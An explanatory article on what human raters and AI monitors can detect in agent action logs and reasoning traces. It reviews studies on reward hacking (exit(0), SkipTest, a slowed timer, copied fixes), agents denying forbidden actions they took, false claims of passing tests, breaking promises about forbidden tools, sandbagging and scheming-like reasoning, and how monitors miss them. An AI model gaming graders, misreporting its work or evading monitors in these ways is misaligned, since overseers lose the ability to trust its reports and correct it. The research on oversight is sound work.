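# What human raters can see in agent trajectories and reasoning traces

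## How rating work moved from chat replies to agent runs

AI companies pay people to judge what their models produce. These people are called raters, annotators, labelers or AI trainers, depending on the employer. Firms like Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor usually recruit them as contractors for the developers. Training uses their judgments to push the model toward whatever they marked as good. ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%* reports that Deel, a payroll company, counted more than 70,000 people doing this work across more than 600 organizations.

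In the first years of chatbots, raters saw a question and one or more replies, all of it short. Since about 2024, many raters have worked on agents, which are models that take actions such as running code they have written or clicking through websites, and report back only at the end. One attempt by an agent at one task is a run, and the full record of a run is its trajectory. A trajectory has several parts. The action log is the surrounding software's record of commands, edits, and their results. The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text the model writes before it acts or answers, which raters may or may not be shown. The final message is what the user receives when the run ends, and it may be one paragraph long even when the trajectory fills many pages.

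### Comparing replies

In the older task a rater reads a prompt and two replies to it, and picks the better one. A single pick is worth very little, so the developer collects a great many and fits a second model to them. This reward model takes a prompt *x* and a reply *y* and gives back a number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

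$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

If the two numbers are equal, A has a 50% chance of being picked, and if A's number is higher by 2, the chance is about 88%. Fitting means choosing *r* to make the raters' picks as likely as possible. The developer then uses the reward model's scores to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and shifts toward whatever scored well.

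The score *r* depends only on the prompt and the reply. If raters can't tell a correct reply from a confident wrong one, the two get about the same score, so training doesn't favor the correct one.

People still rate chat replies. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI and critique the replies. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, a reviewer summarizes what the user wanted and then scores several versions of the reply from one to seven. The reviewer also gets an overview of the user's past conversations with the chatbot. Most of the criteria concern manner, such as flattery, emojis, stock AI phrasing and claims to personal experience. Reviewers flag obvious factual mistakes but otherwise don't assess accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read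 by humans to improve responses*.

The formula treats disagreement between raters as noise around an honest judgment, but raters don't always judge honestly. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes an interview in which one contractor who had worked for several companies admitted to choosing at random or picking the worst output on purpose.

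### Why the work changed

*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine, dates the shift to roughly the start of 2025, when people in the industry began to worry about a plateau. Training on human grades had produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be very useful. Software engineering was the exception, because a computer can check whether code compiles and prints what it should. A model could therefore learn to program by trial and error without anyone judging each try. Developers set out to build comparable tests for work that a compiler can't check, such as financial analysis or advertising copy.

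Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at startups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI, probably give the best public description of how this works. An environment is a setting in which the model can act, such as a copy of a code repository or a clone of Airbnb's website. A task is an instruction plus a grader. The instruction might be to fix a bug, or to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. The model attempts the task, the grader scores the attempt, and training reinforces the strategies that scored well. The grader is usually automatic, either a set of software tests or a language model with a checklist.

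The shift started with OpenAI's o1, which learned from math and coding problems with checkable answers. Labs have since moved on to office work such as expense reports, pivot tables and customer databases. Coding tasks have also grown, from making a few tests pass to using an issue tracker and an editor as an engineer would. One founder expected the next tasks to be longer, with many steps across several browser tabs.

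People don't do the grading themselves because training requires too many attempts at each task. Common training algorithms compare a model's attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A rater who spent five minutes on each of 128 attempts would need more than ten hours for one task. People have therefore moved to work that is done only once per task: inventing the task, writing the grader, and checking that a model can't fool the grader. Interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. The startup Mechanize estimates that training then uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a cheap, badly built task wastes more money than it saves.

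The vendors have followed the money. Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly human-labeled data and now sell environments as well.

### Four kinds of bad behavior

A grader only approximates what its designer wanted, so a model can earn a high score in a way the designer did not intend. This is called reward hacking. Barber and Denain give an example from coding, in which a model is given a repository as it stood on some past date and asked to fix a bug. If the builder was careless, the repository still holds later versions of the project, and the model can find the real fix and copy it. Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become better behaved over the previous year. One founder said checking for reward hacking took "many many iterations".

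The remaining examples are invented. Evasion of instructions means ignoring or working around an explicit constraint while appearing to comply. For example, an agent told not to edit a settings file might write a script that edits it, then report that it left the file alone. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. A model that can solve a set of chemistry problems might get them wrong in a test because a high score would lead to restrictions. Scheming-like reasoning is reasoning about hiding aims, managing what overseers see or protecting goals from training, even if no action follows. For example, a model could write halfway through a task that it should keep the log tidy because someone will review it.

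Raters need different kinds of evidence to identify these behaviors. The commands an agent ran show whether it copied a future fix or edited a forbidden file. Sandbagging depends on what the model could have done and why it didn't, and a wrong answer looks the same whether the model was unable or unwilling to give the right one. Scheming-like reasoning is by definition in the reasoning text, so a rater who doesn't get the reasoning trace can't find it.

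### What the newer tasks put on the screen

The closest account of people marking reasoning is second-hand. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe writes as someone who trains language models and describes the side job of a friend, R, a student of mathematics and philosophy. R worked for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, where he wrote math questions that each had a single final answer. The model received the answer and tried to write the steps leading to it. R marked the first wrong step and supplied the correct one. The model then tried again from that correction, keeping the steps before it, and R checked the new steps. It typically took up to three or four corrections to get a derivation that was correct throughout. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve every question and answer.

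R did read reasoning traces in full, but under unusually favorable conditions. He had the right answer, and the traces he was paid to read almost always contained a mistake, because the platform deemed a question too easy and paid him nothing if the model solved it quickly. Someone who reads traces for signs of reward hacking has neither advantage, since there is no answer key and most runs may be clean. R also only had to check whether each line followed from the lines above it. He never had to ask whether the text reflected how the model had really reached its answer, and that question could hardly have come up because the model had the answer before it began.

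Dzieza found other workers whose job was to explain every step they had taken toward an ideal answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, so that a model could learn to follow the pattern. Some of what looks like a model's candid inner monologue may therefore be modeled on text that contractors wrote in that voice.

The main evidence about people who judge whole agent runs is job advertisements. Turing wants engineers with at least five years' experience to rank trajectories, justify the rankings in writing with evidence, and verify the model's output by reading code, running commands and checking logs. Cohere, which develops its own models, offers contractors in Canada 40 Canadian dollars an hour to assess agent trajectories on coding and debugging requests, among other duties. These are the clearest cases of raters having access to a run's record. But an ad describes the job as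 the employer imagines it, and is a poor guide to how much of a long log raters actually read.

Much of the work of rating agents doesn't involve reading their logs. The Barcelona company Sovrano AI is hiring software engineers to give tasks to coding agents, compare two solutions and explain which is better. The listing, AITraining.jobs' *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI, up to $100/hr*, compares this to reviewing a colleague's pull request, a proposed change to shared code. A pull request shows which lines changed, so a rater can catch one of the failures that Sovrano names, a test that passes without proving anything. But the changed lines don't show whether an agent copied its fix from a later version of the project, and a copied fix would look like excellent work.

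Rubric writing takes people even further from any particular run. A rubric is a checklist of what a good answer contains, which a human or automatic grader uses to score answers. Dzieza follows a contractor under the pseudonym Katya. On her first project at Mercor, hundreds of people wrote prompts, the ideal response to each, and a detailed list of criteria that defined the ideal. Each task took several hours. Other workers grade the rubrics or use them to grade chatbot answers. Fortune (2026) describes Mercor contractors who do this for small tasks like a financial memo or a legal brief.

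Some rubric projects lead up to agent runs. Mercor has teams of bankers, lawyers or consultants play the staff of an invented company and produce a hundred or more documents for it, including emails and calendars. A second team then tries to make a model fail in this simulated office and writes new rubrics where it does, often under a time limit that managers shorten as the project goes on. The second team watches the model work, but it hands over a list of criteria, which covers only what its writer thought of. If a rubric checks that the growth rate is correct but not where the figure came from, an agent that found the number in a stray answer file will pass.

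Raters who change projects often are unlikely to get to know one model's habits. A screenwriter whose essay Longreads picked up worked on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, and wrote rubrics for some of them.

The least documented job is checking the automated graders. Sacra's *Claude Code and Codex Power Programmatic Evals* reports an operations lead at Scale AI as saying that the team runs four or five layers of checks on what agents produce. Coding agents run the first layer, which covers between 80% and 90% of the work, and people make the final cross-checks where a small formatting error could break a task. Three months earlier, internal checks on projects where models operate a computer's screen had been too unreliable to trust. This is one manager's secondhand account, but it is consistent with the volume of work that 128 attempts per task would create.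 The people making the final checks are probably looking for formatting errors in results that machines have already filtered.

Barber and Denain mention another human check, for tasks a model never completes. Such a task may be impossible, so a second annotator tries to solve it without help from any existing solution. This tests the task and doesn't require anyone to read the runs.

### How much of the work is trajectory review

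Nobody outside the companies seems to know how much rating work has moved from chat replies to agent runs, and the available figures measure something else. Scale AI's head of product for agents told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. Scale AI is a vendor describing its own market, and its figure covers many kinds of work, including building a fake banking website and reading what an agent did on it.

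Job boards don't reliably measure trajectory review either. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 open roles in twelve categories, including "Agentic & RL Envs". The Sovrano role is in that category, but it involves judging finished code. Counting the category would therefore include roles that aren't trajectory review, and it could miss raters who do read logs, because their roles could be listed under "Coding" or "AI Evaluation".

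Worker accounts offer only weak evidence. Bianet lists "evaluating machine reasoning" among contractors' tasks without giving details. Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers and describes jobs ranging from rubrics to recordings of pots and pans clanging in a kitchen, but none that consists of reading an agent's log from start to finish. He may have missed such work, because the people he quotes are mostly writers, designers, lawyers and academics, while the companies that advertise for trajectory reviewers want programmers. Confidentiality agreements are also standard in the trade.

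## What the action log and the reasoning add to the final message

A rater judging an agent run can see up to three things: the final message, the action log and the reasoning trace. The agent writes the message and the trace, but it can't reword the log. Many rating jobs show little beyond the finished work, so it matters how much raters would learn from the log and the trace.

### What the final message leaves out

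Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of a run reaches the final message. They used a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, mostly Claude Code, in their own repositories. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, each of them an action such as reading a file or running a command. A language model split every final message into separate claims. Matching rules, with a model for the harder cases, then paired each claim with at most one action in the log. Omission is the share of actions that no claim refers to:

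$$\mathrm{Om}(L, R) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of actions in } L \text{ that match a claim in } R}{\text{number of actions in } L}$$

Here *L* is the log and *R* is the agent's report (its final message). If a log has 59 actions and the report refers to three of them, omission is 1 − 3/59, or 0.949, which was the study's median. The mean was 0.906, so the average report referred to about one action in eleven.

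That result is less bad than it sounds, because each claim can match only one action. The median log had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, and a report with those numbers can't score below 0.93 however honest it is. "I updated the twelve configuration files" would count as one action mentioned and eleven omitted. For the study's second measure, a model read only the report and listed the types of action it implied. These lists scored 0.20 on average against the real logs, where 1 is a perfect match, but this measure also penalizes a list for being short.

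Comparing individual claims with the log gave more worrying results. In one check, the researchers looked by hand for an action that supported each of 99 claims, and found none for 63 of them. The sample was chosen to cover different kinds of verdict, so this isn't an estimate for all claims. One agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had searched the text of the test files but never run them. Another reported pushing its changes to the remote repository, but its log contained no push. A rater with the log could settle either case by searching for the command.

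A thin report is only a weak warning sign, because omission was just 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Having the agent's plan may even mislead a rater who doesn't have the log. Agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average, and the further the work departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead of the work. The rater could find that the plan and the report agreed and be reassured without good reason.

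Sometimes the final message contradicts the log. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, built a simulated bank where four open-weight models handled customer requests under a forty-section manual. Software scored all 3,120 conversations from the actions the agents executed and the messages they sent.

One of the rules lets customers withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, counted from the day after signing. The date in the simulation is always October 26, 2026, so a customer who signed on October 11 is one day late and the agent should refuse. In the typical failure, the agent runs the withdrawal command, which succeeds because the simulation doesn't block forbidden actions. The customer then sends a scripted reply that assumes the agent refused and asks for an exception. The agent answers that the period has expired and it can't process the withdrawal. Anyone who reads only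 the conversation sees a correct refusal and misses the completed withdrawal recorded in the log.

Agents broke a rule in 287 conversations. In 26% of these, two AI judges agreed that the agent had denied an action it had taken. Huyut coded 100 conversations without seeing the judges' labels and mostly agreed with them on denials, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures agreement between two raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The size of the effect is uncertain because the scripted reply may prompt the denial.

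The agents may not have been trying to hide anything. Denials were most common, at 41% of violations, in the setup where the model wrote its list of actions and its message to the customer in a single reply. In several of these cases, the model listed the withdrawal among its actions, then corrected its date calculation partway through the message that followed.

### Reward hacking

The detection rates in the rest of this section all come from monitors, AI models that read runs and score them for suspicious behavior. These rates show how much evidence a run holds for a machine that reads all of it, but not how often a person would find that evidence.

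A reward hack has to change something that affects the score, so it is usually visible in the code or the commands. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, collected many examples in MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). In one run, an agent had to speed up a training script without skipping the training, but it put a link to the original model where the newly trained one should have gone. In another, the agent had to speed up a program for graphics chips, and it replaced the clock that the scoring script would read with one that ran a thousand times slower.

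MALT holds 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. Contractors and employees reviewed 2,690 of them by hand, judging 1,014 benign and finding behavior that could distort an evaluation in the other 1,676. Nobody has thoroughly checked the remaining 8,229 runs, which METR presumes to be benign with an estimated error rate of 6%. At that rate, nearly 500 runs would be mislabeled, far more than the number of natural examples of bad behavior in the whole dataset, so the monitor tests use only the reviewed runs.

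The 103 reward hacks in MALT are natural, meaning that nobody told the models to cheat. METR found them through odd scores, automated classification and searches for words like "cheating" and "hack", and people then confirmed each one. The dataset therefore probably underrepresents hacks with ordinary scores and none of these words, which would be harder to catch.

Each monitor read a run in chunks, with the first five messages repeated each time for context, and gave a score from 0 to 10. The best monitor, GPT-5, reached an AUROC of 0.96 on reward hacking. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing would give 0.5. METR estimates that its staff can review about 5% of runs during an evaluation, and it set the cutoff so that 5% of benign runs were also flagged. At that cutoff, the best monitor flagged 87% of the reward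 hacks.

METR next hid the reasoning traces from the monitors, which made little difference to how well they detected reward hacking. However, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit from seeing the reasoning, because few of the hacking runs included any. Nearly half came from OpenAI's o3 and have no visible reasoning, and according to the dataset's breakdown, only 45 hacking runs do. With so few, a single run changes the detection rate by more than two percentage points.

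### Why OpenAI found a large benefit

In OpenAI's March 2025 paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model while it learned to code by reinforcement learning. During training, the model discovered two tricks that it came to use on nearly every task. It called `exit(0)`, which exploited a bug to end the program before all the tests had run, or raised a `SkipTest` exception, which made the testing software skip the tests. One version of the monitor saw only the model's actions and outputs, and the other also saw its reasoning.

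| What the monitor saw | Detection rate, `exit(0)` | Detection rate, `SkipTest` | Both hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

About 77% of the flags raised with reasoning were for one of the two known hacks, compared with 81% without it, so the extra detections did not come from indiscriminate flagging. Some of the remaining flags were probably for other kinds of hacks.

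Both tricks were visible in the actions, and Baker and colleagues could identify the runs that contained them afterwards with a simple text search. GPT-4o was shown the relevant line but often didn't recognize it as a hack. This is understandable for `exit(0)`, which is normal in a program and was a hack only because of a bug in this testing setup. The agent's reasoning often included an explicit plan to get around the tests.

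The results therefore most likely conflict because the monitors differ. METR's best monitor was GPT-5, which is much better than GPT-4o at working out what code does, so it depends less on the agent's explanation. The hacks also differ, since a replaced clock looks wrong in any program but `exit(0)` doesn't. Testing both monitors on the same runs would separate the two explanations.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) offer a framework that fits this reading in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They assume that the property a monitor is looking for, such as whether code bypasses its tests, depends only on the prompt and the output. A perfect reader who had both would therefore not need the reasoning. If reward hacking is a property of this kind, reasoning helps to detect it only because real readers are bad at reading code.

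Their main result concerns a reader who has the reasoning but not the output. Let δ be the accuracy that an ideal reader gains by seeing the prompt and the reasoning instead of the prompt alone. Then

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y; Z \mid X)}$$

The mutual information under the root measures how much, on average, the reasoning reduces uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already knows the prompt. If it is zero, a reader gains nothing from the reasoning. If it is 0.02 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.4 bits), even an ideal reader gains at most 20 percentage points. For larger values, the bound soon passes 100% and stops being useful.

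Reasoning can be very informative about the output and still be no help with *Y*. The reason is that only part of its information about the output bears on *Y*:

$$I(Y; Z \mid X) = I(O; Z \mid X) - I(O; Z \mid Y, X)$$

The left side is the useful part. On the right, the first term is everything the reasoning reveals about the output, and the second is what it reveals about the output apart from *Y*. Suppose an agent reasons at length about which sorting algorithm to use, then writes code that works only on the test cases. Its reasoning might predict most of the code but reveal nothing about the cheating, which would make the left side zero. Informative reasoning is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a monitor to benefit. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports something similar in practice: on some multiple-choice questions with a planted hint,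 two small models gave the hinted answer only when they reasoned first, and monitoring still wasn't fully reliable on those questions.

Even when the evidence is in the text, a limited reader may miss it. Anwar and colleagues show that a real monitor falls short of an ideal one by at most the sum of two errors. The first, the information gap, is the monitor's error in predicting the agent's output from its reasoning, and it would be large if the agent reasoned in a private code. The second, elicitation error, is the monitor's failure to recognize the property it is checking for even when it knows the output. They expect elicitation error to be the larger of the two for now, since current models aren't good at hiding messages in their reasoning.

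METR's slowed clock is a clear case of elicitation error. The code was in the log, with a comment calling it a "performance trick", but the monitor, o4-mini, scored the run 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. Models also make this kind of mistake when they only have to compare a claim with a log. On the 99 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, a model marked 67% as supported, while the human coder marked 36%. Most of the model's errors favored the agent. Because of these errors, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

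*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores reasoning on legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored well on both. But an AI model gave the scores, and the tests used ordinary difficult questions, so they provide little evidence about a model that is trying to hide something.

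OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) compared the layers much more broadly, in 24 test environments. In almost every setting, monitors with access to reasoning did substantially better than monitors with only actions and final outputs. Many of these environments test for things that the actions can't show. In some, the prompt contains a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether it changed the model's answer. In others, the monitor has to identify which of several known methods a model used on a math problem, and two methods can give the same answer. So the overall advantage of reasoning doesn't conflict with METR's finding about cheating in code.

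In one of the December results, OpenAI varied how long its monitors thought about runs by o4-mini, and extra thinking helped more when they could see the agent's reasoning. This counts against the idea that reasoning merely makes up for weak readers, because a monitor that thought for longer should then depend on the reasoning less. The explanation may again be that a monitor can't recover information that never appeared in the actions, however long it thinks. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* also found action-only monitoring much weaker, in small models that pass text through the same layers several times.

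Asking the agent directly is a poor substitute for reading its action log and reasoning. When OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done "something sketchy", monitors learned more from the reasoning before the reply than from the reply.

### Hacks that no single step gives away

A reader can point to the line of code that slows a clock or exits early, but some hacks in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) have no such line. In each task, the agent gets a table of data and has to write a program that predicts one column. It can score its program on a public test set any number of times until time runs out. The researchers also score the final program on held-out data that the agent never sees. Every task has a shortcut that raises the public score and fails on the held-out data.

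In one kind of task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user, and the number to predict is

$$y = \beta^{\top} x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

Here *x* is the row's 50 features and βᵀ*x* is the part that a program can legitimately learn. The offset *b*ₑ is specific to entity *e* and does not depend on the features. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can get the offset by looking up an entity's average in the training data. This lookup does not work for new entities. A second kind of task is similar, except that the agent can copy answers from near-identical rows.

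Shortcuts like these are often visible in the submitted program, though they take up little of it. In 409 runs, at least one of two AI judges classified the hack as directly visible in the code, and the lines the judges quoted made up a median of 8.7% of the program.

In the third kind of task the labels are coin flips, so a program that doesn't cheat has an expected accuracy of 50%. An agent can still get a good public score by trying many programs and keeping the one that scores highest. In the smallest version, the public test set has 20 rows. A program that guesses has about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 of them right, but if an agent tries fifty unrelated programs, there's about a 95% chance that at least one will. The winning program can look ordinary. In all 41 coin-flip runs that both judges called reward hacking, their evidence came from the trajectory rather than from anything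 directly visible in the code. The steps they cited covered a median of 52% of the run.

The problem is the number of attempts and what the agent concludes from the best one. A rater who compares finished programs, as in a code review, has almost no chance of catching this. A rater who reads the log in pieces, as METR's monitors did, could miss it too, because the instructions tell the agent to keep trying ideas and checking the score, so each piece could look normal on its own.

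These 41 cases aren't certain. The two judges agreed only moderately on the coin-flip tasks (kappa of 0.52) because they had different thresholds for what counts as luck. They could also see the held-out scores, which a rater might not get. Prasad and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on a small set of mostly difficult runs. When the two judges agreed, they matched the human label in 18 of 23 cases.

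Across all three kinds of task, the judges classified 57% of runs by seven agents as reward hacking, and the agents were often open about it. Another model read what the agents had written in the 681 runs that both judges classified as hacks. In 291 of them, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful method. In another 113, it questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the result anyway. So an agent's own writing can contain evidence of a hack while presenting it as a success, and a rater would need to know some statistics to see the problem.

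An agent's prose is also easier to change than its behavior. When Prasad and colleagues added a rule against such shortcuts to the prompt, the rate of hacking fell by only about 6 percentage points. But in matched pairs of runs where the agent hacked both with and without the rule, it called its method invalid in 27% of runs with the rule, compared with 10% without it.

### Evasion of instructions

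A rater needs to compare the agent's actions with its instructions to find evasion. In one MALT run, the task was to train a model without using handwritten responses. The agent wrote its own example answers, including one about the capital of France, and put them in the training data. Writing examples is normal practice in machine learning, so a rater who saw the log but not the task would have no reason to object. A monitor that gets the first five messages with every chunk sees the task, but it could still miss a constraint that the user adds later.

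Sometimes the agent itself states the constraint it later breaks. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 in some tests broke explicit promises never to use forbidden tools. A rater needs to see both the promise and the tool call to notice this, because the call might look routine by itself and the promise looks like good behavior.

Of the 45 MALT hacking runs with visible reasoning, 25 are labeled as ignoring task instructions. METR's finding that reasoning added little therefore applies to this behavior at least as much as to tampering with scores. This makes sense because whether an action was forbidden doesn't depend on what the agent was thinking.

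An agent's reasoning can show whether it meant to break a rule. Many of the wrongful withdrawals in Huyut's bank were probably honest arithmetic errors. Rules that depended on counting days failed in every setup. Adding a second copy of the model to approve each action didn't help with the withdrawal window, plausibly because the copy miscounted in the same way. An agent that miscounts the days leaves the same log as one that knowingly ignores the deadline. Raters might be able to tell the two apart by their reasoning, but Huyut ran the models with reasoning turned off.

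The difference may not matter to a rater who only has to mark a run as acceptable or not, but it matters for training. A model that can't count days needs a calculator, which wouldn't stop a model from breaking rules and then denying it.

### Sandbagging and scheming-like reasoning

In one MALT run, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it wanted to be a weaker model. It planned to show some confusion, make a few errors and then submit a formula it knew didn't fit. A rater with only the action log would see an agent that struggled with a hard problem and got it wrong.

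When monitors could read the reasoning, the best AUROC for detecting sandbagging was 0.91, and the best detection rate was 78% at a 5% false alarm rate. Both figures are lower than for reward hacking. Hiding the reasoning made detection worse. METR describes the change as meaningful harm in one place and a slight dip in another.

The way these runs were produced favors the reasoning over the action log. METR produced 1,505 of them by telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet to behave in ways that a sandbagging model might. METR also told it not to get caught in its code or outputs, and the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it was following instructions. A second model then edited the traces, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". Few real saboteurs are likely to state their intent so plainly. Also, 268 of the runs are labeled only for reasoning about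 the task, such as whether it is a test. If the agent then does the work properly, the action log contains no evidence of that reasoning.

Given all this, it's surprising that the monitors didn't do much worse without the reasoning. Part of the explanation must be that the prompted sandbagging was clumsy. METR says the prompted examples are often obvious. Another 419 runs are refusals, and an agent that refuses a task or stops halfway leaves visible traces.

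There are almost no natural cases of sandbagging. METR looked for it in ordinary runs and found none of the severe kinds. It found 32 runs where an agent gave up with plenty of resources left, but these could be simple failures. METR also warns that real sandbagging may be impossible to detect in a single run, even with the reasoning, and that evaluators may have to compare a model's results across many tasks. A rater who sees one run at a time can't make that comparison.

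METR also tested whether monitors depend on clear writing. It had a model rewrite the reasoning traces to be shorter, vaguer, in a mix of languages, or full of irrelevant musings. The monitors did about as well as before. People might do worse, since they easily misread even ordinary reasoning.

Scheming-like reasoning appears only in the trace, and there is some evidence that models produce it. The LessWrong essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* describes evidence that models sometimes consider how their present behavior will affect later versions of themselves, and that some call those versions their future selves.

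Such reasoning can be hard to judge. Suppose a model in training believes one answer is right but knows the grader expects another. It reasons that giving the expected answer would keep its honesty from being trained away. It then seems to dismiss the thought but still gives the expected answer.

In the action log, the model gives the expected answer, which a rater would normally mark as correct. A rater who also reads the reasoning has something to flag but still can't be sure why the model chose that answer. It may have acted on the thought it seemed to reject, or it may have chosen the expected answer for the usual reason, that it scores well.

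Specialists have the same difficulty. OpenAI researchers found that after a lot of reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning about tests and training could become so elaborate that they struggled to say whether the model thought it was in an evaluation. Users of ordinary coding tools see much less reasoning. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any, and the median passage was 40 characters long.

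## How people read reasoning text

Monitors often caught more bad runs when they could read the agent's reasoning, but a person reading the same text might not. Reasoning traces are mostly in ordinary English, yet someone who reads one may not understand how the model got its answer. Several groups have tested this since 2025. Participants in the main experiments had to work out which sentence led to which, decide whether an answer was right, or judge whether the reasoning contained a mistake. They weren't looking for misconduct.

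### Which sentence led to which

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence in a trace a later one depended on. To get an answer key, they experimented on the model. They picked a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the target again. If the new version meant something different, the target had depended on the deleted sentence. In symbols, sentence *c* influences target sentence *t* if

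$$M(q, S) \neq M(q, S \setminus \{c\})$$

Here *M* is the model, *q* is the problem and *S* is the set of sentences before the target, in their original order. The left side is what the model writes after all of *S*, the right side is what it writes when sentence *c* is missing, and the sign between them means "differs in meaning". The researchers turned off the randomness in the model's output, so only the deletion could change the result. They never deleted the sentence directly before the target, because the model would write it again. Another model rated the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 10. The researchers counted 2 or below as a change and 8 or above as no change, and left out the scores in between.

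The 80 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and answered 50 questions each about traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solving grade-school math problems. Each question marked four sentences, exactly one of which influenced a later target sentence. As a hint, participants saw the opening words of the target as the model rewrote it without the influential one. They picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. A science background, a higher degree, familiarity with AI and more time spent on a question made no detectable difference.

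One example shows why the task is hard. In a problem where James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because when that line is removed, the model plans what to find first instead of writing the target. An earlier sentence that restates the problem's numbers, including the 60 meters, is the more obvious choice, but the model still writes the target without it, presumably because it can get the 60 from the problem itself.

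The test is strict because deleting a sentence reveals its influence only if the model can't get the same information elsewhere. If a fact appears in two places and the model could use either, neither counts as a cause. A participant who picked the sentence with the 60 meters had a reasonable idea of where the number came from, but the answer key marks that choice wrong. The test also measures what changes the next sentence, which may not affect the final answer. People therefore probably misread the content of a trace less badly than the 29% suggests, but the result is still good evidence that they can't tell from the text which sentences influence the model.

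People picked the right sentence much less often on Qwen3's traces (20.9%) than on DeepSeek-R1's (37.8%). The Qwen3 score is below chance, so the text may have misled readers, but with only about 25 questions per model, a few unusual questions could also explain it. Pooling readers' answers didn't help much. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only 40% of the time. Agreement among raters about why a model did something is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

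### Whether the answer is right

A rater may notice that an answer is wrong without knowing which sentence of the reasoning mattered. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on high-school graduates, using math, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose participants who could follow the reasoning but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

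There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either the raw reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer.

Palod and colleagues report each group's accuracy and its recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Half of the answers were wrong, so accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers that people rejected. Rearranging gives

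$$\text{wrong answers rejected} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - \text{recall}$$

For the group that saw only the answer, this is 2 × 53.8 − 60.9, or about 47%.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% |
| Raw reasoning trace | 76% | 45% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 48% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% |

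The trace made people accept many more right answers but didn't help them catch wrong ones. People rejected 46% of the wrong answers both with and without the trace, according to a separate table in the paper that directly reports how often they accepted wrong answers.

Palod and colleagues overstate their results when they call traces "persuasive but not informative". If traces were purely persuasive, people should also have accepted more wrong answers. Overall accuracy rose from 54% to 60%, so the trace carried some information. But all of the improvement was in recognizing good answers, which doesn't help much when a rater's job is to find failures.

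In this table, the rejection rate for wrong answers was clearly higher only with the arguments for and against, by about six percentage points. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The 15-point rise in the acceptance rate for right answers is less likely to be chance, at roughly twice its standard error, but that calculation treats every judgment as independent when each person made several.

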